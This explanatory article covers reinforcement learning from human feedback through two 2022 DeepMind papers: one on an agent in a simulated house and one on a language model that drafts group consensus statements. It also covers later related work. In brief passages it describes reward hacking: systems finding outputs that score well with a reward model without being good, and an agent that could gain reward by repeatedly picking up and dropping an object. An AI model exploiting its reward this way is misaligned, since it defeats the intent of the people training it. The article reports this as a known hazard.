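# DeepMind's 2022 papers on human feedback for interactive agents and consensus-finding language models

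## How AI systems learn from human judgements, and what two 2022 papers changed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a rule to score it. Developers collect judgements and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the system by trial and error to earn higher scores from the reward model. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

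In the same month, two teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published papers that adapted the method to cases it handled badly. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated house. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write short statements that might be acceptable to everyone in a group that disagrees about a political question.

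Nineteen people, credited as the Interactive Agents Team, built the house agent. Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap led the effort, and Federico Carnevale led part of it. The team had already built an agent that learned by copying people, and wanted to make it better than copying alone allowed. The language-model paper has eleven authors, including Michiel Bakker, Michael Henry Tessler, Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield. Five of the eleven had also worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot of the same year that learned from human feedback. No one is an author of both papers, though the Interactive Agents Team thanks Botvinick in its acknowledgements.

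Only the Bakker paper is a direct predecessor of the "Habermas machine", a system for drafting group statements that appeared in *Science* in 2024. According to the citation in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), seven of the *Science* paper's twelve authors also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Both systems use one model to draft candidate statements and a reward model to predict, from a person's written opinion, how that person would judge each draft. The house agent is related to this work only in that it came from the same laboratory in the same year as the Bakker paper and used the same general method.

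### The recipe as it stood in 2022

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which is code that returns a number for how well the system is doing. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Abramson and colleagues give the example of asking someone to set a cup down near you. People can phrase and fulfil that request in many ways. The cup's colour should make no difference, and "near" is vague. Code that handled all this would be very hard to write, but a person watching can usually tell at a glance whether the cup is in the right place.

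Researchers had been replacing such code with human judgement for years. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form of the method to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. From 2019 researchers applied it to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text. By 2022 the standard version was InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail.

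The team began with GPT-3, a model that had learned from internet text to predict the next word, and hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer. The last step required no human labelling. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

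Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These figures measure success by the preferences of the people who supplied the training data, or of people much like them. Ouyang and colleagues also checked with a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

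There is a well-known hazard in the last step. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a system that pushes hard enough on the stand-in will find outputs that score well without being good. The usual remedy, as Lambert sets it out, is to maximise

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the system close to where it began, and a small one gives it more room to chase reward.

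Training methods have changed since then. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some newer methods train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

### From choices to utilities

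A reward model has to give each output a number, but people in the standard recipe supply only choices: this one over that one. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each option has a utility U, a number for how good the option is to the person judging, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two:

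P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula thus allows for people who usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one through error or whim, more often when the two are close.

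To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. The model scores both outputs in a comparison and receives a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. Suppose it scores A one point above B. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

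Since only gaps matter, adding 10 to every utility would change no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. This causes no trouble when ranking answers to a single prompt by a single standard, but it is a problem when adding up different people's utilities, because the formula doesn't guarantee that a 3 for one person is worth a 3 for another. Bakker and colleagues needed to combine people's utilities into one score for the group, using a rule called a social welfare function. They state that they assume the utilities are comparable, for simplicity.

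### Two ways to use a reward model

Once a reward model exists, developers can use it to change the system or to choose among the system's outputs.

Reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the system's weights, so that after training the system produces better behaviour without further help. Abramson and colleagues took this route. Their agent continued to learn by copying recorded human actions (behavioural cloning) while it also learned to raise its predicted reward. It is hard to see how else they could have used their reward model, since an agent dealing with a live person cannot play out the same five minutes sixteen times and keep the best version.

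A system that writes short texts can do something similar through reranking, which Lambert discusses as best-of-N sampling. The system produces several outputs, the reward model scores them, and the system returns only the highest-scoring one. Reranking doesn't change the system's weights. Bakker and colleagues had their model draft 16 candidate statements and kept the one with the highest predicted welfare for the group.

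Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training and risks the drift described above. Reranking is simpler to set up but requires extra computation every time it is used. With 16 drafts and a group of five, the reward model has to make 80 predictions to select one statement. Reranking also can't produce anything better than the best draft in the batch. Bakker and colleagues chose it because they could swap one social welfare function for another without retraining the model that writes the statements. They also cite earlier results in which reranking did as well as reinforcement learning or better.

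The researchers had, however, fine-tuned their writing model to imitate statements that participants rated highly for quality, so human feedback did affect its weights.

### Comparing two whole outputs

The standard method depends on a person being able to compare two complete outputs and say which is better. This is easy to arrange with text, because a model given the same article twice will produce two summaries that a reader can compare.

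Comparing episodes is much harder in the simulated house. Each five-minute episode has its own arrangement of rooms and objects, conversation and tasks, which a human player can make up on the spot. In one recording, the player asks for a row of yellow fruit, and in another, for a tissue roll to be put in the bathtub. A rater comparing two episodes would have to weigh the difficulty of the tasks as well as the agent's skill. Abramson and colleagues call this an "apples vs. oranges" comparison.

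The team considered two ways around this problem. One was to start both episodes from identical conditions and have the human attempt the same interaction twice, but a robot's surroundings are hard to reset, and long interactions soon diverge even when they start identically. The other was to have people grade one recording at a time with a number, which introduces arbitrary choices of scale. The team settled on a mixture in which annotators watched a single recording and marked the moments where the agent made progress or slipped back. The team then treated each mark as a preference between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies unchanged, with A and B now representing two points in time.

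Abramson and colleagues argue, from experience with their own setup, that comparing episodes side by side is impractical. They accept that such comparison works well for language models. Bakker and colleagues in effect still relied on it, because their participants rated several statements on the same question and the team then turned the ratings into pairs.

### One set of preferences for everyone

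The other assumption is that judgements from many people can train one reward model that represents them all. Bakker and colleagues object that existing methods treat human preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static". They grant that this is reasonable for summarising an article, since its facts determine much of what a good summary contains. It is a poor fit for a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich.

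Without data on who made each choice, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula cannot distinguish annotators who disagree from annotators who share a weak preference. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines annotators of whom 60% want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. The model would fit this split with a utility gap of about 0.4 in favour of directness. It would fit the same gap if every annotator slightly preferred directness and chose it 60% of the time. Training on this reward then pushes the system towards directness for all users, including the 40% who want caveats.

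Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly themselves and their contractors, and wrote that inputs on which people disagree needed more study.

Bakker and colleagues dealt with this by giving the reward model one participant's written opinion along with the question and the candidate statement. The model predicts how strongly that participant would agree with the statement, so the same statement can score high for one member of a group and low for another. This addresses the "homogeneous" part of their complaint better than the "static" part, because the model uses each opinion as the person wrote it at the start of the round. The house agent's training still assumed shared preferences. Most recordings had a single annotator, and everyone's marks trained one utility function. That seems reasonable for a task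 involving a tissue roll and a bathtub, since people will mostly agree on what counts as progress.

Researchers still disagree about whether one reward model can represent everyone. Gârbacea argues that it serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that models should learn each individual's preferences. Gârbacea also presents the counterarguments that models trained the usual way already satisfy hundreds of millions of people, that common standards make systems possible to audit, and that a system that has learned a user's preferences can manipulate that user more easily. Gârbacea proposes personalising style and level of detail while keeping the same accuracy and safety rules for everyone. This proposal accepts much of the opposing case and leaves open who decides the common rules.

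*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, agrees with the complaint about a single target but puts non-negotiable minimum objective standards first, even though they would rule out many preferences that people really have. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a more technical survey, treats the usual method as a hidden voting rule, because combining differing judgements into one reward model already means deciding how much each person's preferences count.

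Bakker and colleagues took on a problem that personalisation would not have solved. A chatbot can give one user a blunt answer and another a cautious one, but a group that has to agree on a speed limit needs a single text. Its members will still disagree even if each receives a perfectly tailored reply.

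## Training an agent in a simulated house from marks on recordings

Two players share the simulated house, called the Playhouse. Each steers an avatar that can walk around, pick things up and type messages. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions. The other, the solver, carries out the instructions or answers the questions, and the agent plays this role.

### Why copying came first

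*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the Interactive Agents Team's first paper, explains why the team used imitation to bring its agent close to human behaviour before asking people to judge it. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never does what anyone asks. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a person has to watch about a thousand to see one success, and a long run of identical "failed" verdicts gives the agent nothing to learn from. People could still say which of two failures was less bad, but the team expected that to be very slow.

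For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team recorded pairs of people playing five-minute episodes. The recordings came to nearly three years of play and contained 778,808 different instructions. Setters often worked from a prompt, such as asking the solver to bring them something, and made up the details. They could also invent their own tasks. One asked the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock.

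In behavioural cloning, the agent receives what the human solver saw and read, and training makes the human's next action more probable. The loss for one recording is

−Σ ln π(action at time t | everything observed up to t)

where π is the probability that the agent gives to an action. The team added a second exercise in which the agent had to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. The resulting agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the rate for human solvers.

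Copying has a weakness that more data doesn't remove, because the loss gives every moment the same weight. Players in the recordings were idle 69% of the time on average, and doing nothing at the right moment counts as much as the grasp that completes a task. The agent's mistakes also take it into situations that no human solver got into, where it has no example to follow.

### Marking progress and mistakes

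Next, Abramson and colleagues had people give instructions to the imitation-trained agent and recorded what happened. In some episodes a second person watched from the agent's point of view, took over when it failed, finished the task and handed control back. The recordings of these episodes show mistakes followed by corrections, while recordings of two people mostly show long stretches of good behaviour. The team collected feedback on all of these recordings.

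Raters could move back and forth through a recording and click on any moment to mark it. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress on it, and a negative mark when the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. In the guidelines' example, the instruction is to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earn a positive mark. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over earns a negative one. Raters also marked each thing the solver said. Wrong answers received negative marks, and relevant questions, such as which of two balls the setter meant, received positive ones.

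Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. This work was in addition to the playing. According to Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the whole project gathered more than 25 years of interaction from hundreds of participants.

### Turning marks into utilities

The reward model has almost the same design as the agent and starts from the imitation-trained agent's weights. It takes the images and dialogue of an episode up to time t and outputs one number, the utility U(x_t). It needs the history because whether an action is good depends on what came before. For example, grabbing a red fruit is a mistake if the setter has just asked for a row of yellow ones.

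The team called its training method the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. It applies the usual preference formula to two moments of one episode, an earlier one with utility u₁ and a later one with utility u₂. The loss depends on the marks between them:

- only positive marks: −ln σ(u₂ − u₁)
- only negative marks: −ln σ(u₁ − u₂)
- no marks: C × (u₂ − u₁)²
- both kinds of mark: the pair is left out

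A positive mark pushes the later utility above the earlier one, and a negative mark pushes it below. The squared term keeps utility roughly level while nothing notable happens, and the constant C sets how strongly. Only the algorithm in the appendix includes this term, as the main text describes training on marked pairs alone.

In the recording where the setter wants a tissue roll put in the bathtub, a rater gave positive marks for picking it up and putting it in the right place, and negative marks for errors such as dropping it on the floor. The sequence and utilities below are made up to show the arithmetic.

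| Moment | Mark | Invented utility | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter gives the instruction | none | 0.0 | |
| Agent reaches the roll | none | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Agent picks it up | positive | 1.3 | +1.2 |
| Agent drops it on the floor | negative | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| Agent picks it up again | positive | 1.3 | +1.1 |
| Agent puts it in the bathtub | positive | 2.8 | +1.5 |

Utility rises by 1.2 between reaching the roll and picking it up, giving a loss of 0.26 for that pair. The drop lowers utility by 1.1, for a loss of 0.29. If the model had scored the drop as an improvement of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.97, and training would have lowered the utility after the drop relative to the utility before it. The pair formed by the instruction and the drop is not used in training because both kinds of mark occur between them.

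During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

The last column of the table shows these rewards, with many small steps combined in each row. They add up to 2.8, the final utility minus the initial one. This makes it harder to earn reward by repeating the same actions, since an agent that keeps picking up the roll and dropping it loses about as much as it gains. But this depends on the utilities being accurate. If a drop lowered the utility by 0.5 and a pick-up raised it by 1.2, the agent would gain 0.7 each time it repeated the two. No training pair tests for this directly, because any stretch that contains both a pick-up and a drop has mixed marks.

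### Invented mistakes, and a weaker alternative

A reward model could do fairly well on this data by learning that picking things up is usually good, whatever the setter asked for. To counter this, the team made a negative example for about a third of the training episodes by replacing either the setter's instruction or something the solver said with language from another episode. For example, the movements in the tissue-roll recording would be wrong if the instruction were to fetch a lemon.

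The finished model could distinguish good answers from bad ones. When the team replaced an agent's correct answer with wrong ones, the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible mistakes than for nonsense.

The researchers also tried a more direct approach, an autoregressive reward model that predicted at each time step whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. They used these predictions as rewards of 1, −1 and 0. An agent trained on these rewards did better than the imitation-trained agent but significantly worse than one trained with the inter-temporal model. The team doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the autoregressive model has to predict exactly when a rater will click, while the inter-temporal model only has to put moments in the right order.

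### Practising with a recorded setter

Reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than live human players could reasonably take part in, so the team relied mainly on setter replay, a method it had first used in 2020 to help agents through the early stages of training. The simulator recreates the house from a recorded episode and replays everything the human setter did and said, step by step. The agent acts freely as the solver, and the reward model scores it.

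The agent kept learning to copy people while it practised, which kept its behaviour close to theirs. The researchers also tried the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, but found that only the part of the agent that decides when to speak needed it.

The team also trained agents to imitate human setters. Solvers that practised with these artificial setters did as well in live tests as solvers that used replay, but worse on difficult instructions.

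### Results on scripted and human-judged tests

The easiest tests to run were six scripted tasks, in which code gives an instruction and checks the result. In "Position", the agent has to put one named object next to another. Further imitation training stopped helping after about 700,000 updates, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent with added reinforcement learning beat the one trained only by imitation on all six tasks.

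Scripted tests can mislead, though. The team's 2021 paper described how hard it was to anticipate every valid answer to a question about colour, such as "cyan" or "sky blue". Correcting the scoring of the counting task could shift results by up to 30%. For comparison, Abramson and colleagues trained another agent directly on the scripted rewards. It did well on the scripted tasks but scored poorly when people judged its attempts to follow instructions written by other people. This is the clearest evidence in the 2022 paper that the agent trained on human judgement learned something that hand-written rewards did not teach.

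Those human judgements came from a procedure the team had introduced in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). The simulator replays a recorded episode up to a chosen point, then hands control to the agent. People watch the result and mark it as a success or a failure. This takes less than a sixth of the human time that live testing needs, and it ranks agents in much the same order. For the feedback experiments, the team used 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to give the agent difficult instructions, and each agent attempted every scenario ten times. Setters asked, for example, for a triangle of cushions on the bedroom floor or for three objects in ascending order. The agent's controls had no action for a few of the requests, such as eating two fruits. The agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded significantly more often than the imitation-trained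 agent, and it finished sooner.

People judged the new agent successful 89% of the time in live five-minute sessions. The paper gives this as 92% of the human level in some places and 93% in others, and Google DeepMind used 92% in its announcement. These figures imply that human solvers succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. Live scores probably understate the improvement, since the team had found earlier that people give somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents.

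The researchers also varied the size of the networks, from 5 million to 165 million parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped at every size, and larger agents did better. On both the scripted tasks and the 162 scenarios, a 71-million-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning beat a 165-million-parameter agent that had only copied people.

Finally, the team tested whether it could repeat the whole cycle on one task, building towers. People asked the imitation-trained agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked the recordings, and the team trained a new agent. The team then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the marking and training.

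| Tower builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained agent | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| Human players | 61% |
| After two rounds of feedback | 72% |

The agent outperformed human players at this task, which it would have been unlikely to do by copying them. This took 121,000 episodes on one kind of instruction, and the team tested only two rounds of the cycle. Repeating the cycle is hard to avoid because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so raters need to mark new recordings as the agent improves.

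### Where the method falls short

During practice, the setter is a recording and can't respond to the agent. Raters gave positive marks to useful questions, so the reward model can reward the agent for asking which ball the setter meant, but the recording then continues as it did with the original solver. The agent therefore gets little practice at real conversation, and it can only practise tasks that someone has already recorded.

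Gains were also smaller for language than for movement. Abramson and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from work on chatbots but don't identify a cause. Their training settings may have contributed, since they gave reinforcement learning half the weight of copying for movement but only a fiftieth for language.

For harder tasks, the method's main limitation is short-sightedness. Raters find it easier to judge what is happening now than how it affects a distant goal, and the method gives every mark equal weight. If raters usually mark an action as a step backwards, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, an agent might not take apart a badly built tower if raters had usually marked dismantling as a mistake.

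The discount factor adds to the problem by reducing the value of future rewards by 4% per step. If the agent receives a new image 3.75 times a second, as its 2021 predecessor did, a reward 15 seconds away is worth only about a tenth as much as an immediate one. The researchers suggest collecting judgements over longer stretches, but note that such feedback would be scarcer.

### Later agents and judges

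Abramson and colleagues expected that large models with internet-scale training would reduce the need for purpose-made data. Other DeepMind researchers soon tested this idea on the task of judging whether an agent had succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) took Flamingo, a model already trained on large collections of images and text, and trained it further to answer questions such as whether the agent had put the cactus to the left of the sofa. Their data included hundreds of thousands of recordings from the same simulated house. On kinds of task missing from its training data, Flamingo judged success more accurately than a detector built specially for the house. Du and colleagues cite the 2022 feedback paper as related work, but they compared Flamingo with a different model, one that judged whole episodes.

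*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, trained further on gameplay. The SIMA Team still uses the Playhouse as one of its training environments and records some pairs of people as setter and solver. The team credits the 2020 paper for the Playhouse but does not say that its reward model derives from the 2022 one.

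Much of SIMA 2's training relies on human recordings and on tasks with checkable results, but the agent can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks that suit the current situation, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The first model can change the task as the agent plays, which a recording of a human setter can't do. Human preferences affect this practice mainly through the scoring instructions, which the team adjusted until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of attempts. The 2022 team had found it impractical to compare attempts in open-ended play. The SIMA Team could do so because it also recorded players attempting set tasks from saved points in a game.

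The researchers tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had kept out of the agent's training. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same Gemini judge scored both the training and these results, so they could partly reflect the agent learning what that judge scores highly. A separate test in which a person gave the instructions is more convincing. An agent that had practised on Gemini's tasks got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The team reports that SIMA 2 still has a short memory and struggles with very long tasks.

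SIMA 2 also practised in photorealistic worlds that the Genie 3 model generated as the agent moved. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor to Genie 3 with sound and more advanced physics. Google DeepMind is also developing agents for physical robots, whose surroundings cannot be reset in software. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the company's newest model for these robots in November 2026.

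## Training a language model to write statements a divided group accepts

Unlike the team behind the house agent, Bakker and colleagues needed judgements from people who disagreed with one another.

### From written opinions to one statement

The team used 2,922 vetted debate questions on moral and political issues in the UK. In each round, four or five British crowd workers considered one question. They rated a position statement, which is the question turned into a claim ("We should lower the speed limit"), to show where they stood. Each then wrote an opinion explaining their own view. The finished system turned these opinions into a statement as follows:

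1. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, read the question and all the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements.
2. The reward model read the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and predicted how strongly that member would agree with the draft. It did this for every member and every draft.
3. A social welfare function combined each draft's predicted scores into one number for the group, and the system returned the draft with the highest number.
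4. The members rated the statement for agreement and for quality.

The team had no ratings to train on at first, so it prompted ordinary Chinchilla to write statements and asked people to rate them. It then retrained the model in two rounds. As with the tower-building agent, the team repeated the cycle so that people would judge the kind of output the improved model produced.

### Why the team collected two ratings

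The team fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that people had rated highly for quality, and trained the reward model on the agreement ratings. The paper's main text gives the quality cut-off for fine-tuning examples as 6, while an appendix gives it as above 5 for training examples and above 6 for those used to check progress.

The two models needed to learn different things. Chinchilla had to learn what a good consensus statement looks like on any topic. People on opposite sides of a question can often recognise clear writing and a fair treatment of the opinions, but whether they agree with a statement depends much more on who they are. If the team had picked its fine-tuning examples by agreement, many would probably have come from questions on which the group already agreed. Almost any sensible statement would score well on those questions, so the examples would have taught the model little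 about handling a dispute.

The reward model, by contrast, needed to learn why one person accepts a statement that another rejects, and quality ratings contain little information about that.

### Predicting agreement from a few sentences

The reward model takes a person's written opinion as input, so it can make predictions about someone new without a record of their past choices. But its only information about that person is what they chose to write. Someone who supports a lower speed limit because of a dangerous road near a school may not mention fines or speed cameras, which leaves the model little basis for predicting how they would react to a draft that proposes both.

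Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested how much the amount of text matters, using written opinions on abortion from 42 people who had each rated five statements. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, estimated how likely each statement was as a paraphrase of each person's opinion. These estimates matched the ratings better when the model was given more of the opinion, but the match was still fairly weak with the full text. The model had no training on agreement ratings, so the result is better evidence of the value of longer opinions than of the 2022 reward model's accuracy.

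Later systems predict a person's reaction in other ways. *Supernotes* (2024) describes a system that drafts fact-checking notes for social media posts. Its model uses numbers that summarise each rater's past behaviour, learned from millions of ratings on Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking programme. People don't have to write an essay, but they need a rating history, which a newcomer to a debate doesn't have. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o, without further training, to predict each person's agreement from what that person had written.

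### Combining the scores

To combine the predicted scores, Bakker and colleagues used a family of social welfare functions with a single adjustable number, α, that sets how much the rule dislikes inequality. For n people with predicted scores u₁ to uₙ, the welfare of a draft is

W = ( (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean of the scores, so a one-point gain counts the same however satisfied the member already is. Raising α gives more weight to the low scores. The formula is undefined at α = 1, but W approaches the geometric mean there (the nth root of the product of the n scores). As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group.

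Suppose four people have predicted scores of 7, 7, 5 and 1 for draft A, and 5, 5, 4 and 4 for draft B.

| Rule | α | Draft A | Draft B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 | A |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 3.96 | 4.47 | B |
| Minimum | ∞ | 1.00 | 4.00 | B |

Two people like draft A a great deal, and one strongly opposes it. None of the three feels strongly about draft B. The choice switches from A to B at an α between 0.5 and 0.6, so a moderate aversion to inequality is enough to change the winner.

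Unlike the mean and the minimum, the geometric mean can pick a different draft when the same number is added to every score. Adding 10 to every score makes no difference to the Bradley-Terry formula, but the geometric mean becomes 14.78 for draft A and 14.49 for draft B, so A now wins. Anyone who uses a value of α between the two extremes therefore has to decide where zero lies on the scale, which can't be determined from people's choices between statements.

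### How people judged the statements

In the main tests, the researchers compared the full system, which used the mean as its welfare function, with simpler ones, including versions of Chinchilla that had instructions or examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model without the final reranking step. Participants preferred the full system's statements to those of the prompted models more than 70% of the time.

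Most of this gain came from fine-tuning. In the team's statistical analysis of the ratings, fine-tuning had an estimated effect of 0.40, and reranking added a small but statistically reliable 0.12. The personalised reward model used for reranking is the most original part of the system, but it contributed less than training Chinchilla to imitate well-rated statements. The full system kept its advantage on questions from topics that the team had held out of training, with estimated effects of 0.26 and 0.35.

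The statements also beat the best-rated human opinion about 65% of the time. This shows that the system did better than adopting the group's most popular opinion as its position. It does not show that the system did better than a human mediator, because the people had written to explain their own views, without seeing the other opinions or trying to find common ground. A fairer test of the model's skill would have asked a person to read all the opinions and write a consensus statement, but the 2022 study had no such condition.

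People can prefer one statement to another and still reject both, so the researchers also measured agreement in divisive rounds, where members had started out on different sides. The full system's statement won unanimous support in 40.8% of these rounds, compared with 32% to 34% for the simpler models. The training therefore brought perhaps one more divided group in twelve to unanimity, but in about 59% of divided groups at least one member still did not support the statement.

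### Leaving people out

A statement could win broad agreement by being bland. In a dispute about speed limits, very few people on either side would object to "Road safety matters, and any change should take account of local needs", and a model could write it without reading the group's opinions. To test whether the opinions made a difference, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a statement. Everyone in the group then rated it without knowing whose opinions the model had used.

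Agreement among the people whose opinions were left out fell by 0.47 points. The model must therefore have drawn at least partly on what people wrote, because a statement made of platitudes would have suited them equally well whether or not their opinions were included. The drop is understandably modest, since someone left out may still share most of their views with a member whose opinion was included.

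The test does not show whether the model gives everyone's opinion equal weight. Evidence from other systems suggests that people with unusual views may be represented less well. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every language model tested wrote summaries that represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. These summaries covered large collections of opinions, though, and a single dissenter is harder to overlook in a group of five.

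### Why changing the welfare function made no difference

The welfare function is easy to swap, so a group could choose the minimum if it cared most about its unhappiest member, or choose the mean instead. However, the researchers found no reliable difference in outcomes when they compared different functions.

The choice of welfare function probably made little difference because the drafts presented few real trade-offs like the one between drafts A and B above. If one draft scores highest with every member, all the rules select it. The 16 drafts came from a single model that was given the same opinions each time and had been trained to imitate well-rated consensus statements, so probably few of them strongly appealed to most of the group while repelling one person.

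Any difference between the rules would also be small and therefore hard to detect. Reranking as a whole improved on an unselected draft by only 0.12, and switching from one rule to another changes the winner in only some rounds, often to a similar draft. Errors in the reward model's predictions would make the difference even harder to detect.

The choice of rule can matter. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models had to choose an option for a group, using cases where two rules gave different winners. When the researchers didn't specify a rule, 95.5% of GPT's choices in the first experiment matched the result of adding up the preferences, compared with 59.2% for Qwen and 43.9% for Claude. Claude also changed its choice in about a fifth of cases when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. Once the researchers stated the rule,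 all three models picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials. An explicit welfare function thus has some value even in a system where it rarely changes the result, because people can see which rule the system follows and object to it.

### Building fairness into the writing

If the drafts are too alike, a fairer way of choosing among them can't help much. Blair and Larson make a related criticism of systems that apply a fair rule only after the statements are written. By then, they argue, the language model has already narrowed the compromises the group can consider, and it is hard to see how. They propose applying the welfare function while the model is writing.

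Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson treat each token as a small collective decision. They prompt a language model separately with each group member's opinion and calculate how probable each possible next token would be if that member were writing. A token that suits everyone has a fairly high probability under every member's prompt. A statement's utility for a member is the product of its tokens' probabilities under that member's prompt.

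In the published version of the paper, Blair and Larson (2026) give an example with two people, one who wants solar power and one who wants nuclear. The statement begins "We should" and has three possible continuations. "Invest in clean energy" has a probability of 0.7 for both people. If the text then continues "with a diverse portfolio", that step has a probability of 0.8 for the solar supporter and 0.9 for the nuclear supporter, so the whole statement has utilities of 0.56 and 0.63. Continuing with "prioritizing solar" instead gives 0.49 and 0.14. "Go nuclear" gives 0.2 and 0.6, and "wait and see" gives 0.1 for each. Under the minimum rule, the diverse portfolio wins because its lower utility, 0.56, is the highest of the four.

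A real statement has too many possible wordings to check. Even with only two options for each of 50 tokens, there would be more than a million billion. Blair and Larson therefore use beam search, which repeatedly extends a few promising unfinished statements and keeps only the best results. They score the unfinished statements by the utility of the least satisfied person.

They also have a version with a mathematical guarantee. It produces a lottery over many statements instead of a single statement, and chooses the probabilities to maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities. This applies the geometric-mean rule from the welfare formula to a lottery. The resulting lottery is in what is called the ex-ante core. For example, suppose two people in a group of five could assign two-fifths of the probability to any statements they liked. They could not make one of them better off than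 under the original lottery without making the other worse off. The guarantee covers only the statements that the method considers, and it does not apply to the single statements that beam search produces. A group that needs one text may also find it odd to draw it at random.

The experimental evidence for beam search is mixed. In the main test, on three questions from the data of the later Habermas machine, Blair and Larson measured how improbable the final statement was under the model representing the least satisfied person. Lower scores are better, and a score of 3 is roughly equivalent to choosing each token from three equally likely options. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for writing four complete drafts and choosing the best by the same measure. But no person rated these statements, and beam search optimizes essentially the same measure used to score it.

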